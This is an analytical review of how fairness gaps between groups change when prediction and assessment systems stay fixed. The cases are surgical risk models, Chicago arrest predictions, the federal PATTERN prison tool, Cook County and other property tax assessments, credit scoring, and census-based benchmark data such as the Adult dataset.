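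They ran two versions of each model. They left one as it was in 2013. For the other, a drift detector tracked the calibration of the scores across all patients and prompted a recalibration whenever it got worse. Recalibration shifts or stretches the scores without retraining the model. Over the decade, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

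The models performed differently for women and men before any drift. Accuracy here is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly at its threshold. Sensitivity is that share among patients with the complication, and specificity is that share among patients without it.

| Women's figure minus men's, 2013 | Mortality | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +12.5 points | +9.6 points | +9.0 points |
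| Specificity | +12.5 points | +11.4 points | +9.3 points |
| Sensitivity | +8.6 points (could be chance) | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |

The models missed a far larger share of pneumonia cases among women than among men, even though their accuracy and specificity were higher for women. Women had fewer complications than men and presumably lower scores, so fewer of them crossed the threshold, whether or not they were about to fall ill. Flagging few patients makes a model look accurate when most patients recover well. A model that predicted that nobody would die would be right 99% of the time. The differences between Black and white patients were much smaller, at most two points of accuracy.

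The next table gives what happened to these gaps after 2013.

| Gap | Model left alone | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, accuracy and specificity: readmission | Widened | Returned to about its first size |
| Women and men, accuracy and specificity: mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy and specificity: pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Women and men, calibration: pneumonia | Narrowed | Held, and ended wider than without updates |
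| Women and men, calibration: readmission | No clear trend | Somewhat wider in later years, which could be chance |
| Black and white patients, accuracy and specificity: pneumonia | Widened | Stayed wide |
| Black and white patients, accuracy and specificity: mortality and readmission | No drift reported | No drift reported |
| Black and white patients, calibration: all three | Held, apart from a rise in 2023 for two models | Much the same |

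A wider accuracy gap can disadvantage either group. Accuracy was higher for women at the start, so a wider gap between the sexes means that men fell further behind. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both races but faster for Black patients. They had started 1.3 points ahead, so their lead presumably became a deficit.

The pneumonia model also shows how two measures of fairness can move in opposite directions for the same predictions. Between women and men, the accuracy gap grew while the calibration gap shrank, so one auditor could report that the model was becoming less fair and another that it was becoming fairer. Both changes occurred because the model got worse for men faster than for women. The model was already more accurate for women, so the accuracy gap widened. Calibration was slightly worse for women in 2013, but it then held steady for them and deteriorated for men until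 the two were similar. The calibration gap for mortality also narrowed over the decade. Davis and colleagues call this improved fairness, which is correct by their definition, although no patient received a better prediction as a result.

Updating the pneumonia model reversed the effect. Calibration improved more for men, who had 91% of the operations and so dominated the data behind each correction. The gap between the sexes was then larger than in the outdated model. Someone who compared the two versions by that gap alone would prefer the outdated one, even though its predictions were worse. This is a good reason to report each group's figures alongside the gap.

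Recalibration gives patients with the same old score the same new score, so it cannot correct an error that affects Black patients but not white patients with equal scores. That may be why it did not close the racial gap in pneumonia predictions. The article is inconsistent about whether updating reduced the drift in this model's accuracy gap between women and men. Its discussion says that updating reduced some of the drift, but its statistical test, which is stronger evidence, found no effect.

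Davis and colleagues do not establish why the models decayed, but their description of the patients suggests one plausible cause. Recorded kidney failure rose from 11.5% of cases in 2013 to 14.6% in the later years, and heart failure from 9.9% to 12.3%, while the readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Because patients were sicker, a model from 2013 would flag more of them, even as fewer were coming back to hospital. Consistent with this explanation, the readmission model caught a growing share of true readmissions while its accuracy fell.

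The study provides little evidence about small groups. Native American patients had 11,396 operations after 2013, or roughly 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that is about three deaths a quarter, too few to measure how well a model predicts them. The racial comparison therefore covers only Black and white patients. Even for women, the 2013 data were not enough to show whether the mortality model caught more or fewer of their deaths than of men's. The article also tests the direction of each trend but shows its size only in graphs. With so many operations, even a small trend can be statistically significant. The models were research models, and no surgeon used them.

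### Two birth cohorts in Chicago

Much larger errors appeared in predictions of arrests. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, used a long-running study of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether police would arrest a person between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to people born in the mid-1990s. A simple model used sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's caregiver. A larger one used 35 features.

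To check calibration, they fitted a straight line through zero relating the predicted probability of arrest to the actual outcome. A slope of 1 means predictions are right on average. In the older cohort, which supplied the training data, the slopes were 0.97 for the simpler model and 0.99 for the larger one. In the younger cohort, the slopes were 0.53 and 0.64.

With a slope of 0.53, police arrested about 21 of every 100 people to whom the model gave a 40% risk. The prediction was too high by a factor of 40/21, or more exactly 1/0.53, which is 1.89. That is an overprediction of 89%. For the larger model, 1/0.64 is 1.56, an overprediction of 56%. (It is tempting to read a slope of 0.53 as an overprediction of 47%, but 47% is how far the outcome fell short of the prediction.)

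Montana and colleagues call this error cohort bias. Two people with the same record and background get the same score, although the one born later has a much lower chance of arrest. The researchers repeated the test within three groups to find out whether cohort bias was really racial bias.

| Calibration slope | White and other | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model, older cohort | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
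| Simpler model, younger cohort | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Larger model, older cohort | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Larger model, younger cohort | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The article's text lists these slopes without naming the groups. The table matches them to the groups in the order the text has just introduced those groups, but elsewhere the article puts Latinos before Black people, so the last two columns may be swapped.

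The models greatly overpredicted arrest in every group, which supports the claim that cohort bias is a separate problem. It is much less clear whether the racial gap changed. The difference between the highest and lowest slopes grew from 0.05 to 0.15 in the simpler model but fell from 0.15 to 0.14 in the larger one. The groups contained only 242, 386 and 424 people across both cohorts, so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

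Sampson, who helped write the 2023 article, adds in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026) that arrests fell most among poor Black youth. This can be true even though the slope was closest to 1 for Black Chicagoans (if the order in the table is right), because a slope measures proportional error. If the simpler model predicted a 50% risk for a Black teenager and 20% for a white one, slopes of 0.60 and 0.45 would put the true risks at 30% and 9%. The score would then be 20 points too high for the Black teenager and 11 for the white one. The error in points matters more if a court acts on anyone above a fixed level of risk.

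Inflated scores would matter less if courts mostly use risk tools to rank people, because a ranking can stay the same even if every score is too high. Montana and colleagues tested whether the ranking held by training a second set of models on the younger cohort and comparing which of its members each set placed in the top quarter for risk. On average, the two lists shared 53% of their names, with a range from 44% to 64% depending on the model. Chance alone would give 25%. When they compared different types of model trained on the older cohort, the lists overlapped by 65% to 98%.

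They conclude that social change damaged the ranking, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for overprediction. The models with the high overlap had all learned from the same people, and two models trained on separate samples of a few hundred people will disagree somewhat even without social change. Splitting the older cohort at random and training a model on each half would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

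Some of the change was concept shift. Having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger one. Having a single caregiver mattered much more for the younger cohort, while sex and self-control had about the same weight in both. Lowering everyone's score by the same factor would therefore have removed only part of the error.

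Adding recent arrests to the features, as real tools do, reduced the overprediction to 67% and 35%. Adding more facts about the neighbourhood did not help, and leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference.

All of these figures concern arrest, which is not the same as crime. According to Sampson, drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder fell by nearly 100%. An earlier analysis of the same people attributed the difference between cohorts about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing, so the old models' errors reflect both. Someone whom police no longer arrest for carrying drugs may still carry them, and a tool could greatly overestimate that person's chance of arrest while being about right about their conduct.

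The study sampled the general population of one city, which differs from the defendants that courts apply their tools to. The age of its models is realistic, however. New York City built a tool in 2003 to predict whether defendants would miss their court dates, and used it without an update until 2020. The error will not always be overprediction. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, so a tool trained on people born in the 1990s might give scores that are too low for the next cohort.

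### PATTERN, the US federal prison tool

Federal prisons provide a larger test, with tens of thousands of releases a year and a single scoring rule. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The bureau's tool, PATTERN, adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and misconduct in prison, with separate versions for men and women. Eligible prisoners in the two lower risk categories can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days, while others earn 10.

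The same law requires regular reviews, which include tests for racial neutrality. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) covers people released in fiscal years 2014 to 2017. The institute's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) adds releases from 2018, and its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) adds those from 2019. For each review, consultants calculated the score that version 1.3 of the tool would have given each person before release, and checked whether the person was arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years.

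The main test compares people with the same score. If Black men with a given score reoffend less often than white men with that score, the tool overpredicts Black men's risk relative to white men's. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for the general version of the tool, which covers almost any new arrest. A minus sign means underprediction.

| Year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men | Black women | Hispanic women |
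|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 0.5 (could be chance) | 2.1 | −13.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 3.6 | −15.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| 2017 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −14.1 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −11.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 2019 | 6.6 | 4.3 | −12.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Overprediction for Black men rose with every group of releases, from almost nothing to 6.6 points. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges in the results section of its latest review that this overprediction "continued to worsen", but in the conclusion it describes these results as "consistent with previous years". That summary is fair for women and Native American men but wrong for Black men.

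The reviews do not explain the rise, but their figures narrow the possible explanations. The odds published in 2021 imply that about 55% of the Black men released in 2014–15 reoffended within three years, compared with about 40% of the white men. Among those released in 2019, the rates were 50% and 43%. The gap in reoffending had narrowed, but the scores had not changed to match. Between the 2018 and 2019 releases, for example, the average score barely changed for either group, while reoffending fell by 3.5 points among Black men and 1.3 points among white men.

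The use of PATTERN cannot have caused this, because the Bureau of Prisons only began scoring prisoners with it in January 2020, after everyone in the table had left prison. The pandemic cannot explain all of it either, because the gap had already grown for the 2016 group, whose three-year follow-up ended in September 2019. The pandemic did disrupt policing during the follow-up of the later releases. For the 2018 releases, the National Institute of Justice also measured the gap after one year, before the pandemic, and found 6.9 points for Black men.

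For Black women, by contrast, PATTERN already overpredicted risk in the data its developers used to build it, and this bias has grown only slightly since. Among women released in 2019, Black and white women had almost the same average score (20.5 and 20.3), but 27% of the Black women reoffended, compared with 34% of the white women.

The averages understate the problem near the cutoff between low and medium risk, where a few points decide whether a woman earns the extra credit. In the 2014–15 data, the gap for Black women averaged about 6 points, but the National Institute of Justice found a gap of about 10 points near the cutoff used at the time.

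An auditor who followed false positive rates instead would have seen an improvement. Among men released in 2017 who did not reoffend, the tool put 50% of Black men and 24% of white men in the higher-risk categories, a gap of 26 points. For the 2018 releases, the figures were 39% and 19%, a gap of 20 points. In between, the Attorney General raised the cut-off between low and medium risk, partly to reduce racial disparities in who earns the extra credit. This benefited Black men by making more of them eligible, but it did not change the scores, which kept getting less accurate for Black men relative to white men.

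These results describe scores that a computer calculated from prison records. For much of PATTERN's first two years, staff calculated the scores by hand, and in November 2020 more than 20% of prisoners had a recorded risk level that differed from the computer's. The levels that prisoners actually received in that period may have been more or less fair than the reviews suggest.

No later figures seem to exist. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, the official list of these reviews, had nothing on PATTERN after August 2024. *Federal Prisons*, a report published that month by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives version 1.3 as the latest version of the tool. The next review should have been the first to include people the Bureau had scored in prison. Until it appears, the most recent public evidence on PATTERN's fairness concerns people who left prison by September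 2019.

### Why some gaps moved and others held

In these records, a model's overall performance was a poor guide to its fairness. Of the three surgical models, the one for readmission changed most across all patients, yet its racial gaps held steady. PATTERN's ability to rank people by risk hardly changed from one review to the next, but its overprediction for Black men grew more than tenfold. A hospital or prison service that checks only overall figures could therefore miss a change in fairness or suspect one that hasn't happened.

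Fairness seems to shift when groups change in different ways that the features don't capture. Readmission became less common for both Black and white patients, and calibration between them held. In Chicago, arrests fell in every group, which made the scores far too high for everyone, but it is uncertain whether the racial gap changed. Among men leaving federal prison, reoffending fell for one group and rose for the other, and a gap opened between them. This pattern is based on a handful of cases, and none of the studies was designed to test it.

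A gap can also be present from the start and hold steady. PATTERN has underpredicted the risk of Native American men by 11 to 15 points in every group of people released from prison, a larger gap than any that drift has produced for Black men. An auditor can keep relying on last year's figure if the gap is stable, but stability doesn't show that the gap was ever acceptable.

Whether the gap changes over time may also depend on which outcome is predicted. PATTERN's separate version for violent offences underpredicted the risk of Black men relative to white men by 3.7 to 5.0 points throughout, with no trend, while the gap for arrests in general grew for the same men over the same years. One explanation is that police changed how they handle lesser offences, where they have more discretion, and that this affected Black men most. The Bureau of Prisons already sorts offences into 19 categories,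 so it could test this by repeating the comparison for each type of arrest.

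## What happens to fairness when prices and incomes move but a model's outputs stay fixed?

Researchers can check property tax assessments sooner than predictions of arrests or surgical complications, whose outcomes sometimes take years to appear. An assessor estimates each home's value, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. When a home sells, researchers can compare the estimate with the price to see roughly how accurate it was. In many places the estimates stay in force for several years while prices change, so researchers can measure how fairness changes while the system's outputs stay fixed.

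### How a frozen assessment can become fairer

The assessment ratio is a home's assessed value divided by its sale price. If every home has the same ratio, every owner pays the same share of their home's value in tax. Assessments are regressive if cheaper homes have higher ratios, because their owners then pay a larger share.

Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. Over the next few years, the first home's price rises by 40% and the second's by 10%.

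| | Cheaper home | More expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed value throughout | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| Market value at first | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Assessment ratio at first | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Market value later | $140,000 | $440,000 |
| Assessment ratio later | 0.86 | 0.82 |

If the tax is 2% of assessed value, the owners pay $2,400 and $7,200 a year throughout. These bills are at first 2.4% and 1.8% of the homes' market values, and later 1.7% and 1.6%, so the tax becomes almost proportional to home value. If the cheaper home had risen in price by 10% and the other by 40%, the ratios of assessed to market value would have become 1.09 and 0.64, and the tax would have become more regressive. If both had risen by the same percentage, the owners' relative burden would not have changed.

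### Cook County's new model

Liu measured such changes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county reassesses one of its three regions each year, so a home normally keeps its assessed value for three years. Until 2018, the assessor's office ran a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted the results by hand without documenting how. A new assessor eventually replaced this with a single machine-learning model, which combines many small decision trees and uses much more detailed location data. The office began using it in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

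Liu measures regressivity by fitting a line to the logarithm of the assessment ratio against the logarithm of the sale price. A slope of zero means the ratio doesn't depend on price, and a negative slope means cheaper homes have higher ratios. The slope for the two homes in the example changes from −0.21 to −0.04. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower.

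Liu estimates the effect of the new system with a difference-in-differences in slopes, which is the change in Chicago's slope after the 2021 reassessment minus the change over the same period in the suburbs, where values were still frozen. For example, if Chicago's slope had gone from −0.43 to −0.20 while the suburbs' slope went from −0.30 to −0.28, the effect would be 0.23 minus 0.02, or 0.21. The regression compares homes only with others that sold in the same township and quarter, so a boom that raises all prices equally does not count as a change in fairness. The method assumes that without the new system, Chicago's slope would have moved in parallel with the suburbs', as it roughly did before the reform.

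Using 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, Liu finds that Chicago's slope improved by 0.216, which removes about half of the regressivity. The improvement appeared in the first quarter and lasted for the two years of the comparison. If the whole adjustment between a $200,000 home and a $543,000 home goes to the cheaper one, its estimated value falls by about $39,000 and its tax by $660 a year. Owners of expensive homes appeal and win more often, but the improvement was just as large in the values after appeals.

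The suburbs had no such gain. The next table compares the old and new values on the same year's sales. Its slopes are not adjusted for the racial makeup of neighbourhoods, which is why Chicago starts at −0.39 here.

| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with the old values | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| Slope with the new values | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
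| Average error at the previous reassessment | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average error at this reassessment | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| Estimated effect on the slope | +0.22 | +0.04 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |

In Chicago, the old regressions applied the same price per square foot or bedroom across a whole township, so their estimates were too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. The new model removed much of that error. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate, so the new model had little to correct. The result in the south is harder to explain, because assessments there were about as regressive as Chicago's when the new model came into use.

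### How firm is the Chicago result?

The estimates are less certain than the number of sales suggests, because the reform came to whole regions at a time and there are only three regions. By Liu's preferred test, an improvement as large as Chicago's would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the reform had no effect, or 8% if the analysis leaves out neighbourhood race. A difference as large as the one between the Chicago and southern results would arise by chance 11% of the time. A stricter check involves treating each region in turn as the one with the reform. With three regions, the lowest probability it can give is one in three, which is the result here because Chicago's improvement was the largest.

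The new model also came with new staff, better data, documented procedures and public code. Liu can separate its effect from that of the change of administration because the new assessor had already reassessed the north in 2019 and the south in 2020 with older methods. Those reassessments improved the slope by 0.00 in the north and about 0.05 in the south.

The 2021 package also included a step to reduce regressivity. After the model had made its predictions, the office sorted the homes in each township into fifths by predicted value and shifted each fifth towards its recent sale prices. This would flatten the slope whichever model made the predictions. The office dropped the step in later years. Chicago's slope was −0.44 in 2018, −0.20 in 2021 with the step, and −0.29 in 2024 without it, so about two thirds of the improvement remained. The market also changed between 2021 and 2024, so it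 is unknown how much of the original gain came from the step.

### Why the same model helped in one place and not another

Liu's first explanation, illustrated by the two-home example, is that uneven price growth changes the fairness of frozen values. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. From 2017 to 2020, with the 2017 values still in force, the slope went from −0.46 to −0.38. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so the change could be mostly noise. The evidence is better for differences between neighbourhoods, where uneven growth should have its effect. The slope calculated from neighbourhoods' average ratios and prices went from −0.23 to −0.05.

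Frozen values can also become less fair. In the northern suburbs, the overall slope worsened from −0.21 in 2022 to about −0.30 in 2025. Liu discusses this change much less than the southern case, but it is the clearest drift in the overall slope in the study. Chicago's slope also worsened, from −0.20 in 2021 to −0.26 in 2024, although that change is within the margin of error. All of these changes partly reflect which homes happened to sell.

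The second explanation is that drift changes the baseline for the next reassessment. A reassessment replaces the old values with new estimates for every home, so its apparent benefit depends on how unfair the old values have become. The northern suburbs are again the clearest example. The new model's first reassessment there, in 2022, had no detectable effect on the slope, while its second, in 2025, improved it by about 0.10. The model's own values were about equally regressive both times, with slopes of −0.21 and −0.19, so the second reassessment looked better mainly because it replaced worse values. Someone who evaluated the model only in 2022 would have concluded that it did not improve fairness.

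Liu applies the same reasoning to the south, where it explains less. The market had removed the regressivity between southern neighbourhoods before the new model arrived. The slope between neighbourhoods was +0.05 there, compared with −0.12 in Chicago. But the overall slope was −0.39 in both places, so the south was just as regressive overall, and nearly all of its regressivity was among homes in the same neighbourhood.

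Some of that remaining regressivity comes from the way it is measured. Suppose two identical homes are each worth $200,000 and the assessor values both correctly. One seller is in a hurry and accepts $180,000, while the other finds an eager buyer who pays $220,000. The ratios of assessed value to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the home that sold for less looks over-assessed. No model can remove this effect, but a model that predicts individual homes' values better can remove real errors. In Chicago, the slope within neighbourhoods improved from −0.70 to −0.55. In the south, it hardly changed, from −0.74 to −0.73.

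The third explanation is about what the model learns from past sales. Prices in the south's cheapest neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, far faster than in its most expensive ones. In 2023 they rose by only 4%, compared with 6% in the most expensive. (Liu calls this a reversal, though prices in the cheap neighbourhoods kept rising and only their lead reversed.) The new values were highest, relative to sale prices, in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, cheap neighbourhoods kept gaining on expensive ones after 2021, and the model set values too low where prices were rising fast. Many of those neighbourhoods were cheap, so part of Chicago's gain in fairness came by luck, from an error that made the tax less regressive.

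Measured between neighbourhoods, Chicago's slope rose by 0.22 and the south's fell by 0.13. About half of the difference between these changes comes from the two regions' starting values and half from their new values.

None of this explains why the model failed to value individual southern homes more accurately. Liu suggests that the 2020 reassessment had already made the easier improvements, since it cut the average error from 35.7% to 26.7%. Liu also tested models built from the assessor's published data. A flexible model matched or slightly beat a simple regression from 2019 to 2022, but did 0.7 percentage points worse in 2023, when prices stopped following their earlier trend. That fits the third explanation, but the county's own model may have behaved differently.

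### Did the reform help minority neighbourhoods?

What happens to fairness depends on whether the comparison holds price constant. In 2018 and 2019, Chicago neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had higher assessment ratios on average. The gap was much smaller in 2020, and from 2021 the neighbourhoods with the highest minority share generally had lower ratios than those with the lowest share.

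Before the reform, the pattern was the opposite among homes with the same price. A home in an entirely minority neighbourhood had a ratio about 34% lower than one in an entirely white neighbourhood. Liu attributes this to the old system, which valued homes partly by their neighbourhood's average and so undervalued homes that were expensive for a poor area. The reform reduced the difference to about 25%. This is an improvement by the principle that homes of equal value should bear equal tax, but it raised the relative burden on minority neighbourhoods at any given price.

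Both patterns can hold because minority neighbourhoods have more cheap homes, and the old system over-assessed cheap homes. An auditor who reported only one comparison could mislead people about who had been overpaying.

The racial result is weaker than the price result. It has a 12% probability of arising by chance on Liu's preferred test, and similar changes followed other reassessments, including the 2020 reassessment in the south, which used the older methods. The main measure also describes neighbourhoods, so it can't show whether a Black owner and a white owner on the same street were treated equally.

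### Detroit and Philadelphia

Liu cites two other American cities where assessments stopped tracking prices. The problem was severe in Detroit, where prices had collapsed. *Assessment Inequity in a Declining Housing Market* (Hodge, Skidmore and colleagues, 2013) compared the city's 2010 assessments with the prices of 8,650 homes that sold in 2009. The homes in the cheapest fifth sold for $1,711 on average, while the city's estimates averaged about $41,000. Their mean assessment ratio was 30, compared with 2.2 in the most expensive fifth. At the full tax rate, the tax on the average home in the cheapest fifth would have been about $1,700 a year, roughly its sale price.

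A legal requirement to reassess often does not guarantee current values. Detroit was supposed to reassess every property annually, but its assessments still went out of date. Hodge and colleagues suggest that the assessors lacked staff and may also have wanted to protect the city's revenue. If the city had valued these homes at their sale prices, the tax on them would have fallen from $18.4 million to less than $4.2 million. Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Tackling Detroit's Over-Assessment Problem* (2021) estimates that the city's property owners overpaid a total of $600 million in the years after the 2008 recession.

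Liu says Detroit's assessments became sharply regressive when prices fell. But the 2013 version of the study covers only one year, so it can't show how regressive they were before the crash. Noisy prices probably make the assessments look much more regressive than they were here, too. Homes in the cheapest fifth had almost as much living space as those in the most expensive fifth, which suggests that many of the lowest prices reflected distress or disrepair.

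Philadelphia had the opposite problem, with prices rising while assessed values were very old. The city did not comprehensively reassess homes between the 1980s and a reform that took effect in 2014. It reassessed all homes again for 2019. *Assessment Frequency and Equity of the Property Tax* (Hou, Ding and colleagues, 2021) measures regressivity with the price-related differential, which is the average assessment ratio divided by an average that gives expensive homes more weight. A value of 1 means that cheap and expensive homes have similar ratios, and assessors regard anything above 1.03 as regressive. (For the two homes in the example, it goes from 1.09 to 1.01.) Philadelphia's figure fell from as much as 1.42 before the reform to 1.28 in 2014 and 1.14 in 2019, a large improvement but still well above 1.03.

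Hou and colleagues also report that the average distance between assessments and sale prices fell from 55% in 2013 to 32% in 2019. This is weaker evidence of fairness, because their measure counts any departure from full market value as an error. If the city had valued every home at half its price, the tax would have been even, but the measured error would have been 50%. Before 2014, Philadelphia's average ratio of assessment to sale price was just over half.

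After the reform, tax as a share of home value fell more in majority-Black and low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, but assessments there became less consistent in the first years. Hou and colleagues, like Liu, evaluate a whole package of changes, so their results don't show what more frequent reassessment would achieve alone.

### Does the same thing happen in credit?

Liu expects similar drift in credit pricing and other systems whose outputs stay fixed between updates. The closest equivalent is the interest rate on an existing fixed-rate loan, which stays the same when the borrower's risk changes. A credit score, by contrast, changes whenever the borrower's file does, even if its formula stays fixed for years, so it can reflect some economic change without an update to the model.

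A credit model's scores can't reflect changes that don't appear in applicants' files. In a recession, two people with identical files may face very different risks of losing their jobs. If layoffs are concentrated in industries that employ more of one group, members of that group will default more often than other people with the same score. A lender that raises its cut-off for everyone to limit its losses will not correct that difference.

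Payment relief can hide risk in the same way. Suppose a government lets borrowers pause their payments and tells lenders to report the paused loans as up to date. Among borrowers with a score of 0.80, 10% of group A and 30% of group B have paused. After the relief ends, 50% of those who paused repay, compared with 80% of the others. The true repayment rate at that score is 77% for group A and 71% for group B, so the score overestimates repayment by 3 percentage points for group A and 9 for group B. As with other concept shift, approval rates would not reveal these errors.

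A law that keeps medical debts off credit reports, as in the earlier example, can improve one fairness measure and worsen another. If group B has more of that debt, its scores and approvals will rise, which improves the impact ratio. But if the debt predicted default, group B will now default more often than group A at the same score.

These examples show what could happen, but researchers need to measure the gaps between groups through a period of economic change to find out how large such effects are. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) attempts this with loan data labelled 2015 to 2024. The paper does not name the data's source, and the recession in the data is simulated, with unemployment jumping from about 5% to over 15% in 2020–21. Across the test years, the racial gap in the rate of positive predictions ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points,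 and the gap in true positive rates from about 1 to 8 points. Both gaps varied most during the simulated recession.

We can infer little about a real lender from those apparently small gaps. John retrained the model every year on all earlier data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model stays fixed. The model was also poor at identifying defaulters. At the cut-off used, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of defaulters caught, was generally below 0.07. With default rates of 15% to 23%, and assuming the model did no worse than chance, it flagged fewer than one borrower in twenty. A gap of 2 points could be large relative to the share of people flagged, and a lender with a more realistic cut-off could see a very different gap.

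The Upstart reports cover real applicants, but Upstart was also revising its model, so the shift in the approval ratio for Hispanic applicants doesn't show the effect of economic change alone either.

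## What happens when the reference data and the group categories change?

To compare groups, an auditor must know who belongs to each group, and often how large each group is. In the United States, most of this information comes directly or indirectly from the census. The population changes between censuses, and the Census Bureau sometimes changes its questions or how it codes the answers. An auditor's reference data can therefore go out of date even if the model and its users stay the same.

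### Checking a dataset against a population

To check whether a dataset is representative, an analyst compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the reference population. If the shares differ, the analyst can weight each person by their group's population share divided by its dataset share.

Suppose a hospital assembles a test set of 10,000 patients, with 1,000 from group C, matching the group's 10% share of the city in the latest census. Ten years later, immigration has raised that share to 20%, but the hospital still tests its diagnostic model on the old records. It can reweight those records by counting each member of group C twice (20/10) and everyone else 0.89 times (80/90).

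The model is wrong for 10% of patients outside group C. Within group C, it is wrong for 20% of long-settled residents and 40% of recent immigrants, whose medical records are short. Recent immigrants used to be a tenth of the group and are now half of it.

| | Error rate in group C | Gap with everyone else | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set as collected | 22% | 12 points | 11.2% |
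| Reweighted by group | 22% | 12 points | 12.4% |
| Reweighted by group and length of residence | 30% | 20 points | 14.0% |
| The city's patients today | 30% | 20 points | 14.0% |

Reweighting by group partly corrects the overall error rate but doesn't change the gap between groups. Every member of group C gets the same weight, so reweighting can't change the group's own error rate, which a fairness auditor needs.

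The finer weights give the right answer here, but only if the hospital recorded how long patients had lived in the country. They also count each of 100 patients from the old records ten times to represent a tenth of the city. The last two rows agree only under the assumption that the model does as badly on today's immigrants as on those of ten years ago. If today's immigrants come from different countries and have different illnesses, no weighting of the old records will show it. Developers who use such weights to train a model face the same limit.

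### The Adult dataset

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness has relied on one old sample of Americans. The Adult dataset, from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, describes 48,842 people by 14 features and is used to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. The dataset's documentation said only that it came from a 1994 census database. By matching its columns, they traced it to the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. The column "fnlwgt", which many users might take for a personal characteristic, is a weight that the Census Bureau calculated to make the sample representative of the country at the time.

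The $50,000 threshold makes Adult an odd test of fairness. In 1994, about 24% of people had incomes above it, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A program that predicted an income below the threshold for everyone would be right about 88% of the time for Black people and 89% for women. A simple model trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, so it seems to work best for the groups that models usually serve worst. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, close to the median income, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more than it did at $50,000. Researchers who tested their methods on Adult probably underestimated how much enforcing fairness reduces accuracy.

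As a replacement, Ding and colleagues used the American Community Survey (ACS) to build five prediction tasks, covering income, public health insurance, employment, moving house and commuting time. The survey goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Each task has a separate dataset for each state and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model on data from one place or year and test it on data from another.

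When a model that predicted income in one state was used in another, its accuracy and its racial gap in selection rates could each rise or fall unpredictably. Adjusting the cut-offs to achieve demographic parity in the original state did not guarantee parity elsewhere. The adjustment also reduced accuracy, by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others.

It also mattered whether developers applied the adjustment nationally or state by state. Without the adjustment, a national model selected white people at a rate 17.7 percentage points higher than Black people. Adjusting it nationally cut the gap to 0.3 points, with 79.2% accuracy. Separate models for each state, each with its own adjustment, had a similar national gap (−0.6 points) and slightly higher accuracy (80.2%). As with pooled job applications, a national gap near zero can hide gaps within states.

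Moving between years had much less effect. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the demographic parity gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. The stable gap is only limited reassurance, because with the model fixed, the gap can change only if people's recorded features do, and the national mix of ages, occupations and working hours changes slowly. Rising pay also lifted more people above $50,000, which could lower accuracy without affecting the gap. This explanation does not cover the other fairness criteria for which Ding and colleagues report similar results. All of these results come from four years of steady economic growth and may not hold in a recession.

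"Retiring Adult" also compared 1994 with 2018. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer, and the paper concluded that neither larger datasets nor social progress removes disparities automatically. That conclusion seems right, but the two figures don't measure a trend, because the models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and that threshold stayed fixed while prices and wages rose. By 2018, about 37% of the people in the data were above it, so the two models had different prediction tasks.

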